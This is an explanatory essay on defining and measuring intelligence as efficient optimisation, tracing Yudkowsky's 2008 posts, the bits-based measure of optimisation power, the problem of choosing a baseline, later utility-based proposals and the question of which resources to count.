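# Intelligence as efficient optimisation: how it differs from power, how it could be measured, and whether it depends on having a body

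## Power, intelligence and the proposal to define one by the other

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently an agent steers the world towards the outcomes it prefers, given the time, computation and other resources it uses. Suppose two locksmiths each have to open the same safe, whose lock has a million possible combinations. One tries the combinations in order and opens it after three weeks. The other listens to the mechanism and opens it in ten minutes. A measure based only on results would score them equally, because both opened the safe. Most people would consider the second locksmith more intelligent, and the same is true under Yudkowsky's definition, because the second locksmith got the same result in far less time.

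The question seldom comes up when people test one another, because an IQ test gives everybody the same time limit and forbids calculators. Whoever scores higher has done more with roughly equal resources. Nobody has equalised the resources of a beaver, or of a program running on a warehouse of processors, so an observer comparing intelligence in such cases has to take the difference in resources into account.

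### Outcomes and preferences

An agent here is anything that acts to make some outcomes more likely than others, whether it is a person, an animal or a program. Yudkowsky more often writes "optimization process" because he also wants to include natural selection, which has no mind and makes no plans. An outcome is a way things could turn out. In chess, the outcomes are final positions, which the rules classify as wins for white, wins for black or draws.

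A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, allowing ties. In the notation of Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008), an agent with the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E prefers B to A, is indifferent between B and C, and prefers D or E to either of them. The ordering doesn't show how much better D is than B. A utility function does, by assigning a number to each outcome, and these numbers matter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one agent assigns 0 to A, 1 to B and 10 to D, while another assigns 0, 1 and 1.1. Both rank the outcomes in the same order. If each can choose between B for certain and a coin toss that yields either A or D, the toss has an average utility of 5 for the first agent, which should take it, and 0.55 for the second, which should choose B.

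Utilities have no natural unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying every one by 5, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) therefore rejects defining intelligence as the average utility an agent achieves. Average utility could be used to compare an agent with itself on two occasions if its utilities stayed the same, but 40 units for a chess program can't be compared with 40 units for a beaver. Yudkowsky starts instead from an ordering of outcomes. An ordering also lets an observer judge a single outcome by itself, while using utilities requires her to attribute probabilities to the agent or its surroundings as well.

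### Steering the future

Yudkowsky developed the definition in daily posts in late October 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His post *Optimization* (2008), from the month before, already contained most of its elements.

The October series opens with a chess puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", but is himself too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he could only name the move that looks best to him, and he would name the same one for both. He concludes that his belief is about how the game will end. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss or a draw would count against the belief.

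He finds the same pattern when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict with some confidence where the car will stop, without knowing where the trip began or which way the car will turn at any junction. Astronomers, by contrast, forecast the movements of the planets by starting from their present positions and running a model forward step by step. The passenger relies instead on knowing that the driver wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the streets. On this account, believing that something is intelligent means expecting it to steer events to where it wants them by a route one cannot foresee.

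One reader objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is also hard to calculate and its final position easy to predict, yet gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the odds at every bumper could work out where the ball ends up without considering any goal, while the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not reveal the winner unless one also knew that he was trying to win. That reply is slightly too strong, because a complete table of odds, covering every position Kasparov might face against a given opponent, would be enough to predict the result without mentioning his goal. The difference is that nobody has such a table for Kasparov or could use one. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain as moving parts and have no need of goals. For weaker observers, attributing a goal is worthwhile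 when it improves the forecast by more than it complicates the description, which it does not do for a coin that always lands heads.

On the second day, in *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky described steering as aiming at a target. He pictures all possible outcomes as a large disc, with the ones the agent likes best at the centre and those it likes equally on the same ring. The more intelligent he thinks an agent is, the closer to the centre he expects it to hit. An intelligent agent may still lose to a strong enemy, but he expects it to lose less badly than a less intelligent one would.

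Optimisation power, the quantity introduced on the third day, is how far an agent moves the world towards outcomes it prefers, regardless of the resources it uses. Yudkowsky measures it by how rare outcomes that good are among all possible outcomes, so hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. His stock example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms would fail to be a vehicle at all, let alone one as good, so its designers hit an extremely small target. The Corolla is highly optimised even though better cars are possible.

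This number doesn't measure effort. Both locksmiths found the one combination in a million, so both get 20 bits. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if methods are ranked by power alone, ignoring time and the number of attempts, exhaustive search, the first locksmith's method, usually comes out on top. On the fourth day Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence that takes effort into account, "efficient cross-domain optimization".

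### What the three terms exclude

The word "optimisation" excludes things that have large effects without steering towards an outcome. An asteroid that hit the Earth would do enormous damage, but given enough warning, people could push it off course with a nuclear weapon or, Yudkowsky says, a can of black paint. The asteroid would not act to get back on its path, and the asteroid belt would not send a replacement. A tiger does steer towards an outcome, since it follows when its prey dodges and waits underneath if the prey climbs a tree. But it is helpless against poisoned meat, because poison lies outside the range of problems a tiger can learn about.

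"Cross-domain" refers to that range, a domain being a kind of problem or environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had immense optimisation power over chess positions and none over anything else. Had the rules let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the machine off the table. That would have taken very little effort compared with the hundreds of millions of moves a second that Deep Blue examined, and Deep Blue could not have predicted or prevented it. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other builds. A person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

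Intelligence can be more or less general, and human intelligence is not fully general. Yudkowsky cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method does well in every possible universe, most of which are pure disorder. He also notes that humans are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. He describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in an orderly world, a domain much wider than a beaver's but narrow compared with all possible universes.

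Natural selection would meet both criteria so far. It produced the bee and the beaver, and it acts on any chain of cause and effect that leads from genes to surviving offspring, whatever domains the chain runs through. The word "efficient" is there to exclude it. Under natural selection, every design has to be built as an organism that then lives or dies, whereas an engineer can discard a whole class of designs without building one. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student does things in an hour that evolution could not do in a billion years. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he compares the two on equal terms, claiming that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can run that test, and in *Optimization* he grants that engineers cannot yet build a butterfly.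 His evidence is how fast they are catching up with a process that had a head start of billions of years.

If intelligence is efficiency, memory and processing power count as resources a system uses rather than as measures of its intelligence. *Optimization* mentions a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replies with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about managers who count lines of code as lines produced when they should count them as lines spent.

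This definition departs from ordinary usage, as one reader objected. Most English speakers would say that a supercomputer thinking at the level of a third-grade pupil is more intelligent than a telephone that reaches second-grade level on a thousandth of the resources. A measure that divides achievement by resources used could easily favour the telephone. The objection seems right about English, but Yudkowsky was recommending a meaning for the word. He kept "optimisation power" for cases where only raw impact matters, such as judging danger. He observes in *Optimization* that if a machine wiped out humanity, insisting that it was "not really intelligent" would not make the outcome any less deadly.

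### Why he wanted such a definition

He set out his reasons in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* on 29 October. Above all, he wants the definition to apply to things that are not human. He asks what would have become of the Wright brothers if they had judged their aircraft by a "Fly-Q" test, with the average pigeon as the standard and marks for wingspan. He thinks an IQ test has the same fault when the subject is a machine. He also objects to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. He compares it to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but does not help anyone design an aeroplane.

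He also wanted the definition to measure intelligence as a quantity. A yes-or-no definition of flight is of little use to an engineer, who needs to know how much lift a wing gives and how much more it needs to leave the ground. The definition also had to allow for shortcuts. Measuring intelligence by skill at chess excludes taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, which in real life may be the creative solution. He admits that these requirements rule out a practical test, since nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem. He intended the definition as an ideal for cruder measurements to approximate.

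The AI researcher Shane Legg compiled 71 definitions of intelligence. Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 that came from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside, and picked out three of the 18 from AI researchers as close to his own. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which covers breadth but leaves out the resources used. Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a space of possibilities that looks immense beforehand. Yudkowsky thought all three lacked a measurement of optimisation power in bits.

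Yudkowsky's remaining aim was to distinguish intelligence from wealth. He notes that when two equally intelligent agents compete, the wealthier usually wins, so the winner need not be the more intelligent. Hanson doubted early on that the theory could make this distinction. Commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that it was not yet clear what distinguished intelligence in this sense from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that had looked unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation and that he would address the matter in the next day's post. There he proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, which Hanson rejected in favour of an economist's production function.

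Even if the division worked, someone would have to identify each agent's resources. A reader of *Aiming at the Target* compared a newly built superintelligent program, able to affect the world only by talking to people, with a person who carries many weapons. Which of them has the better resources depends partly on how intelligent they are, which is what the division was meant to measure. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein could, but he gained only a piece of information in his head, so being inside the head is not enough to make something part of intelligence rather than a resource.

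In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky allows for differences in bodies by declining to rate highly anything that could not build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". The amputation objection is that a measure based on effects in the world makes no such allowance. If a carpenter loses an arm, she can bring about fewer of the outcomes she prefers, so her score falls. But she knows and reasons as well as before, so the measure wrongly counts an injury to her body as a loss of intelligence.

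## Measuring how far an agent steers the outcome

Optimisation power doesn't take into account the resources an agent uses, so an observer needs only the agent's preference ordering and a baseline spread of outcomes to measure it. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the procedure. The observer lists the possible outcomes and gives each a weight, or just counts them if all are equally likely. She ranks them by the agent's preferences, adds up the weight of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total weight. The resulting share shows how small a target the agent hit, and it is often tiny. Yudkowsky says that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Because the shares can be so small, she takes the base-two logarithm of the share's reciprocal, which gives the optimisation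 in bits.

In symbols, let p(y) be the probability of outcome y under the baseline, and let x be the outcome that came about. Then

bits(x) = log2(1 / share(x)), where share(x) is the sum of p(y) over every outcome y at least as good as x.

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each on or off at random when no agent touches it, and an agent wants as many on as possible. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely arrangements. Only one has all ten on, so an agent that turns them all on achieves a result with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits. If it gets only eight on, we count every arrangement at least that good, which includes the 45 with exactly eight on, the 10 with nine and the one with ten. That makes 56 in 1,024, or about 4.2 bits.

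| Switches on | Arrangements at least as good | Share of 1,024 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 62.3% | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 100% | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the target, which is why the last two switches add more to the score than the first eight.

The score never falls below zero, even for an agent that fails and turns every switch off. An untouched panel averages about 1.1 bits, because it sometimes has eight or nine switches on by chance. Yudkowsky reads the score as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if no agent were around, and concludes that a high score is strong evidence of one. A commenter on his post compared this to relying on p-values, which measure how often chance would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If any agent that might be present would score at least 100 bits,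 a score of 10 bits is evidence against an agent, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, and anyone using bits to detect an agent also needs some idea of how well the agent would have done.

The ordering must be chosen independently of the outcome. Otherwise anyone could toss a coin 30 times, say afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit the mind with 30 bits.

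The score also depends heavily on the weights. If each switch were on 90% of the time without the agent, all ten would be on 35% of the time, and the same finished panel would be worth 1.5 bits. The list of outcomes can also distort the score. Suppose a program designed to print the smallest whole number it can prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits and the observer counts every number as equally likely, the program scores 33 bits. If the printer allows twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott published in May 2023, pointed out that if the list included a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break, anything that preferred them unbroken would count as an extremely strong optimiser. The solution is to weight each outcome by how likely it was without the agent, which gives the broken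 laws no weight but makes the score depend on an accurate baseline.

### Adding bits together

The logarithm is convenient mainly because it turns multiplied probabilities into sums, so bits add up over independent problems. An agent that turns on every switch on two separate panels has hit a target with a probability of 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, or about one in a million, so it scores 10 + 10 = 20 bits.

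When results are imperfect, the scores for separate problems add up only if the problems are independent in the agent's preferences as well as in the world. Suppose the agent gets eight switches on at each panel. If it considers another result at least as good only when both panels have eight or more switches on, the total is 4.2 + 4.2 = 8.4 bits. But if it cares only about how many of the twenty switches are on, ten on one panel and six on the other would have suited it just as well. The target is then larger, 6,196 arrangements out of 1,048,576, and the score drops to 7.4 bits.

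Some readers found it odd to add up the bits, since Deep Blue collects more with every game it plays but doesn't become a stronger player by playing more. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows Deep Blue to be seen either as a single effort by its programmers or as a program that solves a new problem in every game. People judging how impressive something is tend to take the programmers' view, and give all the solutions together no more credit than the writing of the program that found them.

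One remedy is to keep the total an agent has exerted on the world separate from what it manages on each occasion. Take a machine that works on a puzzle with eight equally likely positions. It reaches the best position half the time, for 3 bits, and the second best the other half, for 2 bits. Its average is 2.5 bits a try, however many puzzles it gets. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action in just this way. If q(x) is the probability of outcome x once the agent has acted, then

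bits(action) = the sum of q(x) × bits(x) over all outcomes x.

Averaging also removes the effect of luck. A person who set the ten switches by tossing a coin might get all of them on, and that outcome would score 10 bits. But tossing a coin averages 1.1 bits, the same as leaving the panel alone.

### The world without the agent

In the panel example, we are told the baseline, which is that each switch is on half the time. In other cases, someone has to work out what the world would be like "in the absence of optimization", in Yudkowsky's phrase. The AI safety researcher Alex Altair tried in 2012 to give the measure an exact mathematical form, but could not say what that phrase meant. It could mean that the matter making up the agent has disappeared, that the matter is still there but inactive, or that the agent never existed. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) judged his attempt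 promising but inconclusive. It also reported that an earlier search of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, had found no formal definition.

The score can change enormously depending on how the baseline removes the agent. Suppose a pilot lands an airliner safely. If the baseline is that she vanished in mid-flight, the plane would almost certainly have crashed, so she scores a great many bits. If the baseline is that the airline never employed her, another pilot would probably have landed safely too, so she scores almost nothing.

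Removing the agent also makes it harder to say what counts as the same outcome. A tidy room with a robot in it is not strictly the same state of the world as a tidy room without one, so the observer has to ignore the robot when she compares them. This is easy enough for a cleaning robot, but much harder for an agent whose chief aim is its own survival. No world without that agent contains the outcome it wants, so the probability of the outcome without the agent is zero and the agent's score is infinite.

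An idle baseline keeps the agent in place but assumes it does nothing. This suits a machine with an off switch, or a program that affects the world only through a cable and can send nothing through it. It also separates what people do from what they already have. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wanted more credit for turning $1,000 into $1 million than for having $1 million and doing nothing, and an idle baseline gives that result. But it isn't always easy to identify what counts as doing nothing, since a guard standing still may be keeping burglars away. Altair found it even harder to picture the baseline for natural selection or a forest fire, which have no controls to leave untouched. Others would use an agent that acts at random as the baseline instead, which is relevant to the amputation objection.

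Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that any baseline could be a fact about the world, because baselines consist of probabilities, and probabilities describe what an observer doesn't know. An observer who knew everything would have predicted the agent's success, so to her nothing would be an optimiser. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a messy room. An observer gives the room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't lower that score, because the probability is about the room without the robot. Anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can set up the same mess twice and put the robot in only once.

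That answers the worry about knowing too much, but the observer still needs a way to find the probability. In an experiment, the empty room would stay messy every time she tried it, and with a probability of zero the score is again infinite. The robot scores 11 bits only because she chose 1 in 2,048. If she had chosen one in a million, it would have scored 20 bits for the same work. Another commenter in the thread argued that finding the right baseline is the whole problem. Once you can say how unlikely a taco is in the desert, compared with one in Berkeley, you already know most of what you wanted to know about how hard it is to get.

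In December 2023 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, discussed how to construct a baseline for Yudkowsky's story of the drive to the airport. The passenger expects the turns to look random to him, but he also expects the car to reach the airport. To get the natural baseline, in which the driver turns at random at every junction, he has to forget that the driver is steering towards anything, while keeping his other beliefs about the car and the streets. Demski thought it might be clear how to do this in many particular cases, but he suspected that a general method would need a built-in way of recognising agents, since one has to identify an agent in order to forget that it is steering. If he is right, the measure can only be used to test something already suspected of being an agent.

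His alternative uses the observer's honest beliefs. Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, after learning what he chose, she would choose the same thing for that goal herself. This test gives a yes or no answer, though it can sometimes rank agents. Carol ranks above Bob if Alice would still follow Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would abandon Bob's after learning Carol's. The test doesn't require Alice to imagine a world without either of them, but it also doesn't give a measurement in bits.

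### Rare outcomes and hard problems

Even with an agreed baseline, a rare outcome may be easy to bring about. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* by comparing two tasks. In the first, a program has to output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits have to make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings do that, so success scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task, while composing a song seems to need far more intelligence. Ord added a hard problem of finding the best route between many towns, also with just two acceptable answers. For strings of the same length, solving it would score the same as outputting the identical bits.

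Yudkowsky replied that producing a row of identical bits looks easy to Ord because his mind found, without noticeable effort, a short program that does it. A different mind might sing MP3 files effortlessly and struggle with the bits. If a searcher could only submit random strings to a black box that accepted or rejected them, the row of identical bits would be the harder target. He wanted the measure to use random selection as a common baseline, and a more complicated notion, built on top of it, to account for what people find impressive.

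A reply in the same thread pointed out that this depends heavily on the black box returning only yes or no. If it returned a score, such as the number of neighbouring pairs that match, a searcher could go along the string correcting one mismatch at a time and finish within about ten million trials. No such simple score leads step by step to a good song. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on how its good and bad solutions are arranged, which the share of good solutions doesn't show. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had made a similar point: finding the highest peak among many hills seems harder than climbing a single hill, even if both peaks are equally rare. Yudkowsky accepted that his measure ignores this, but answered that a smooth slope for one search method may be a dead end for another, so the shape of the landscape can't provide a neutral scale.

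For easy search spaces, he suggested asking how hard it is to find a program that does the searching. That seems to deal with Ord's first task, since the program for it is so short. It works less well for an example in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The example compares subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. If each problem has exactly one correct answer, 20 binary digits long, a random guess succeeds about once in a million tries, and a correct answer to either is worth 20 bits. But subtraction stays trivial as the numbers grow, while nobody knows a method that solves every large satisfiability problem quickly. A machine that could do so would also solve a vast range of other problems quickly. The commenter objected that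 the measure gives a pocket-calculator program the same score as such a machine.

Nobody in the thread answered this directly, and moving up a level doesn't help much. A program that tries every combination of true and false is about as short as one that subtracts, and it always finds the answer given enough time. The two problems differ in running time, which optimisation power leaves out by design. *What is optimization power, formally?* makes a related complaint, that discussions of the subject ignore computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Bits still measure how unlikely a result was, but the example shows that two agents with equal bits may differ hugely in what they can do, and a measure of intelligence has to capture that difference some other way.

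### Counting how much better an outcome is

*How to measure optimisation power* opens with a different complaint, that a solution may be extremely hard to find but hardly better than the ones people already have. Armstrong imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better, and said that such an AI is not one to fear.

Two people defended the measure. One wrote that if so much extra searching gains so little, then little improvement is possible in that direction, and the AI isn't to blame. The other described a problem so easy to solve almost perfectly that even a good searcher could gain little more. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

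This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how selective an agent has been. Armstrong's point still holds for judging danger, which depends on how much an agent changes the world. The ranking also fails when chance is involved. Suppose one agent always gets nine switches on the ten-switch panel on, while a second gets all ten on half the time and five on the other half. The first scores 6.5 bits and the second averages 5.3. If having all ten on became worth a million times as much as having nine on, the second agent's method would be far better by the agents' own preferences, but their scores would stay the same.

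A utility function contains the missing information, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so a usable score must not depend on them. Yudkowsky had suggested rating a plan by how rare its average utility would be among all possible plans. This accounts for chance, but it still measures rarity, now among plans. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a similar score. If utilities follow a bell curve and the agent achieves a utility one standard deviation above the average, chance would do at least as well about 16% of the time, which gives a score of 2.65 bits. Others pointed out that this was Yudkowsky's measure again, since it uses only the order of the utilities.

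MacDermott's post tries a measure that weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. Write u(y) for the utility of outcome y and w for the worst outcome. The score of outcome x is

log2(T / G(x)),

where T is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes, and G(x) is the same sum over only those at least as good as x. It asks what fraction of the baseline's average utility, counted from the worst outcome up, comes from results this good. If every switch on the panel is worth one unit, all ten on scores 9 bits and eight on scores about 3.5. Doubling the utilities or adding 100 to each leaves these figures alone.

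The post itself acknowledges that the scores change if someone adds an imaginary disaster to the list, with a huge negative utility and no chance of happening. It says this can push the score as low as one likes, but the score rises instead. As the disaster gets worse, the differences between ordinary outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from it, and the score for ten switches goes from 9 towards 10 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's original measure gives. This is still a flaw, because an impossible event can erase the information about utility that the formula was meant to add.

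The post also considers a method by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, that turns a utility function into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2^u. Maximising average utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but a "bit" of improvement is just one unit of utility. Turning on one more switch on the panel adds 1 bit if each switch is worth 1, and 5 bits if each is worth 5.

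A sequel that August approached the matter from the other end, by writing down what a good measure should do and checking whether any measure could do it. It compares the baseline with the spread of outcomes the agent produces, and sets these requirements:

1. Continuity: a slight change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
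3. Translation: adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. Zero: if average utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is 0.
5. Monotonicity: a higher average utility always means a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: an agent that produces one spread of outcomes with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ gets λ times the score of the one plus 1 − λ times the score of the other.
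7. The measure should be interesting and not weird.

The last requirement, that the measure be interesting, is informal. An interesting measure would reveal something that is hard to see from the utilities alone, as Shannon's measure of information did for probabilities.

The impossibility result is that the first six requirements rule out almost every score except average utility. The sixth requires the score to be an average of scores for single outcomes, and the fifth requires those scores to rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth requirement fixes the zero at the baseline's average, so only the unit is left to choose.

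Two suggestions from the comments on the first post show how little that leaves. One counts how many standard deviations the agent gains over the baseline, which gives 1.9 for eight switches on. The other divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.6 for eight switches and 1 for ten. Both are average utility in new units, and both are undefined when the divisor is zero. The sequel presents its result as moderately strong evidence, not proof, that the seventh requirement must fail, since some ingenious choice of unit might still be revealing.

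Every other proposal therefore fails at least one of the formal requirements. Yudkowsky's bits satisfy scaling, translation and convex-linearity but fail the other three. They fail the zero requirement because even an untouched panel averages 1.1 bits. They fail continuity because raising the utility of a worse outcome until it ties with the one achieved suddenly enlarges the target. They fail monotonicity because an agent can get less utility on average but score more bits. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an agent that always gets the middle one averages 3 units and 0.58 bits, while an agent that tosses a coin between the worst and the best averages 2 units and 0.79 bits. The version weighted by distance from the worst outcome fails the same three requirements.

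Altair's 2012 proposal divided the rate at which average utility was rising by its current size. Adapted to compare two distributions of outcomes, the measure is the gain in average utility divided by the absolute value of the baseline's average. It is not invariant under translation, so adding a constant to every utility changes the score. Raising the panel's average from 5 switches to 8 scores 0.6, but the same improvement scores 0.03 if 95 is added to every utility. Altair considered defending this by arguing that utility has a natural zero, at the point where an agent has no resources and can do nothing.

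The most original proposal is Scott Garrabrant's, which gives up convex-linearity. Start with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever its goal. An agent then earns the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an average utility at least as high as it did. Any further disturbance counts as wasted motion. For disturbance the sequel uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

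D(p‖r) = the sum of p(x) × log2(p(x) / r(x)) over all outcomes x.

When the agent raises average utility above the baseline, its score is the smallest divergence D(p‖r) from the baseline distribution p to any distribution r whose average utility is at least as high as the agent's. When the agent lowers average utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence from the agent's distribution to any distribution whose average utility is at least as high as the baseline's.

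This formula gives an infinite score to an agent that is certain to turn on all ten switches, because the only distribution that does as well rules out results that the baseline allows. Measured in the other direction, as D(r‖p), the score is exactly 10 bits. With this measure, an agent that always gets exactly eight switches on disturbs the panel by about 4.5 bits. Making each switch 80% likely to be on gives the same average for a disturbance of only 2.8 bits, so the agent scores 2.8 bits and the rest of its disturbance counts as waste.

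Some of the requirements are open to dispute. For example, someone who wants money might have to choose between a dull job and a robbery that is much harder to pull off and pays less. Monotonicity gives the job the higher score. That is right if only useful steering deserves credit, but wrong if the measure is supposed to show how difficult an outcome was to achieve.

By 2023 Altair had come to think that optimisation needs no utilities. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* he defined it as a system's state moving up an ordering. Natural selection does this without comparing gambles, and so does gradient descent, which trains most modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error. In his view, only agents need numerical utilities, because they have to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a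 post from May 2024, calls a definition based on an ordering alone "quite limiting" and questions how useful it can be.

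## Deciding which resources to count

Exhaustive search, the first locksmith's method, gets the highest possible score for optimisation power, but hardly anyone uses it on large problems. According to *Exhaustive search*, a page in the manual for Timefold's planning software, the method always finds the best solution but is "mostly useless" because the number of candidates grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Tim Tyler raised the point in a 2008 comment on *Optimization* and again in 2012 under *How to measure optimisation power*. He saw no sense in calling a quantity "optimisation power" and then using it "to award a brain-dead algorithm full marks".

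Armstrong answered that slow searches already score lower, because the score depends on the outcome an agent brings about. If an AI's owners will smash it in a year unless it produces something, exhaustive search will earn it a score of zero. Similarly, suppose the locksmith who tries combinations in order needs two seconds for each of the million combinations, and a guard will arrive in an hour. The locksmith can try 1,800 of them, which gives a 0.18% chance of opening the safe and an average score of 0.04 bits. The rival who listens to the mechanism needs ten minutes and still scores 20 bits. If each had a month, both would score 20 bits.

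Tyler conceded that his objection largely failed, since one can build a time limit into the agent's environment. But he still wanted the limit stated, because exhaustive search gets a different score with ten minutes than with ten years. Armstrong saw no problem as long as the score belongs to a particular system, meaning the agent together with its code, hardware and available power. He thought the definition fails only for someone who wants to rate an algorithm in the abstract.

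That keeps optimisation power usable as a measure of results. It doesn't help much with measuring intelligence, because a system can beat the guard with a better method or a faster machine, and the score for the whole system is the same either way. *The ground of optimization* takes the whole-system view further, defining an optimising system as a physically closed one that contains both whatever does the optimising and whatever it optimises. Nothing enters such a system from outside, so an observer doesn't need to list its resources. Yudkowsky's definition does need a list, and in a reply to a reader of *Optimization* he named time, processing power, memory, senses and the means of movement, which an amputee loses. There is an equally good case for including energy and trials in the real world.

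### Time, computation and memory

Time is the easiest resource to count, because it can be measured the same way for any agent. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's article, suggested measuring bits per second instead of a fixed number of bits. But he noted that speeding up a machine would then raise its score, even though a desk calculator that runs a billion times faster is no more intelligent.

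Counting computation removes the effect of clock speed. The fast calculator needs as many elementary operations for each sum as the slow one, so the two score the same. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished between power and effort. Other people can see power from its effects, while effort depends on the method of search and is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the computation used in each. Exhaustive search no longer gets full marks when effort is counted.

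The winner of a contest can also rank below the loser once resources are counted. As Legg and Hutter noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), even chess "can be largely reduced to brute force search". Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but he must have considered only a tiny fraction of the moves it examined, so he achieved far more per move considered. But moves examined may be the wrong unit, because it leaves out whatever Kasparov's brain did to pick the few moves worth considering. That work is hard to count, since nobody knows which events in a brain would be equivalent to one processor instruction.

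Memory has to be counted because an agent can store answers instead of computing them. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so a program can play perfectly by looking up the right reply to each in a table. If an observer counted only time or operations, the program would seem highly intelligent. A table that covered every situation an agent might ever meet would also work across domains without ever reasoning. Counting storage captures what a table uses in place of computation, and even a table for chess would be too large for any existing machine. But an engineer can trade one resource for the other, since a compressed table takes less room and more work to read. Two programs that play identically can therefore swap places in the ranking depending on whether the observer counts storage or operations.

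One reader of Yudkowsky's October posts suggested comparing systems that have the same preferences and the same "sentience quotient", which rates a system by how many bits it can process per second per kilogram of matter. If one system achieves more than the other, the reader argued, it must have the smarter method. The systems would also need to have the same mass, because a ten-tonne machine can process far more than a one-kilogram machine with the same quotient. With that correction, the argument is sound as far as processing goes, but it only applies to systems that match in all three respects.

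### Energy and trials in the world

An agent uses energy for everything it does, including thinking, looking and moving, so its resource use can be counted in a single unit, the joule. But energy use depends on the hardware as well as the method, so the same program scores worse on an old, power-hungry chip.

A commenter on *Optimization*, whom others called Will, asked whether the energy near an optimiser belongs to the optimiser or to its surroundings. He imagined two identical computers running identical software, both locked away under the surface of the moon. Only one has enough heat and chemical energy around it to start nuclear fusion and get out, so the two differ in what they can do to the future. Ben Jones, another commenter, said he would probably judge by results, and that the right way to measure efficiency depends on what the person asking wants to know.

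If the observer counts the energy as a resource, the first computer has achieved a lot but used a lot of energy, which seems a fair assessment. But the second has achieved nothing and used no energy, so she can't judge its efficiency from its record. To call the two equally intelligent, she has to ask what the second would have done with the first one's energy.

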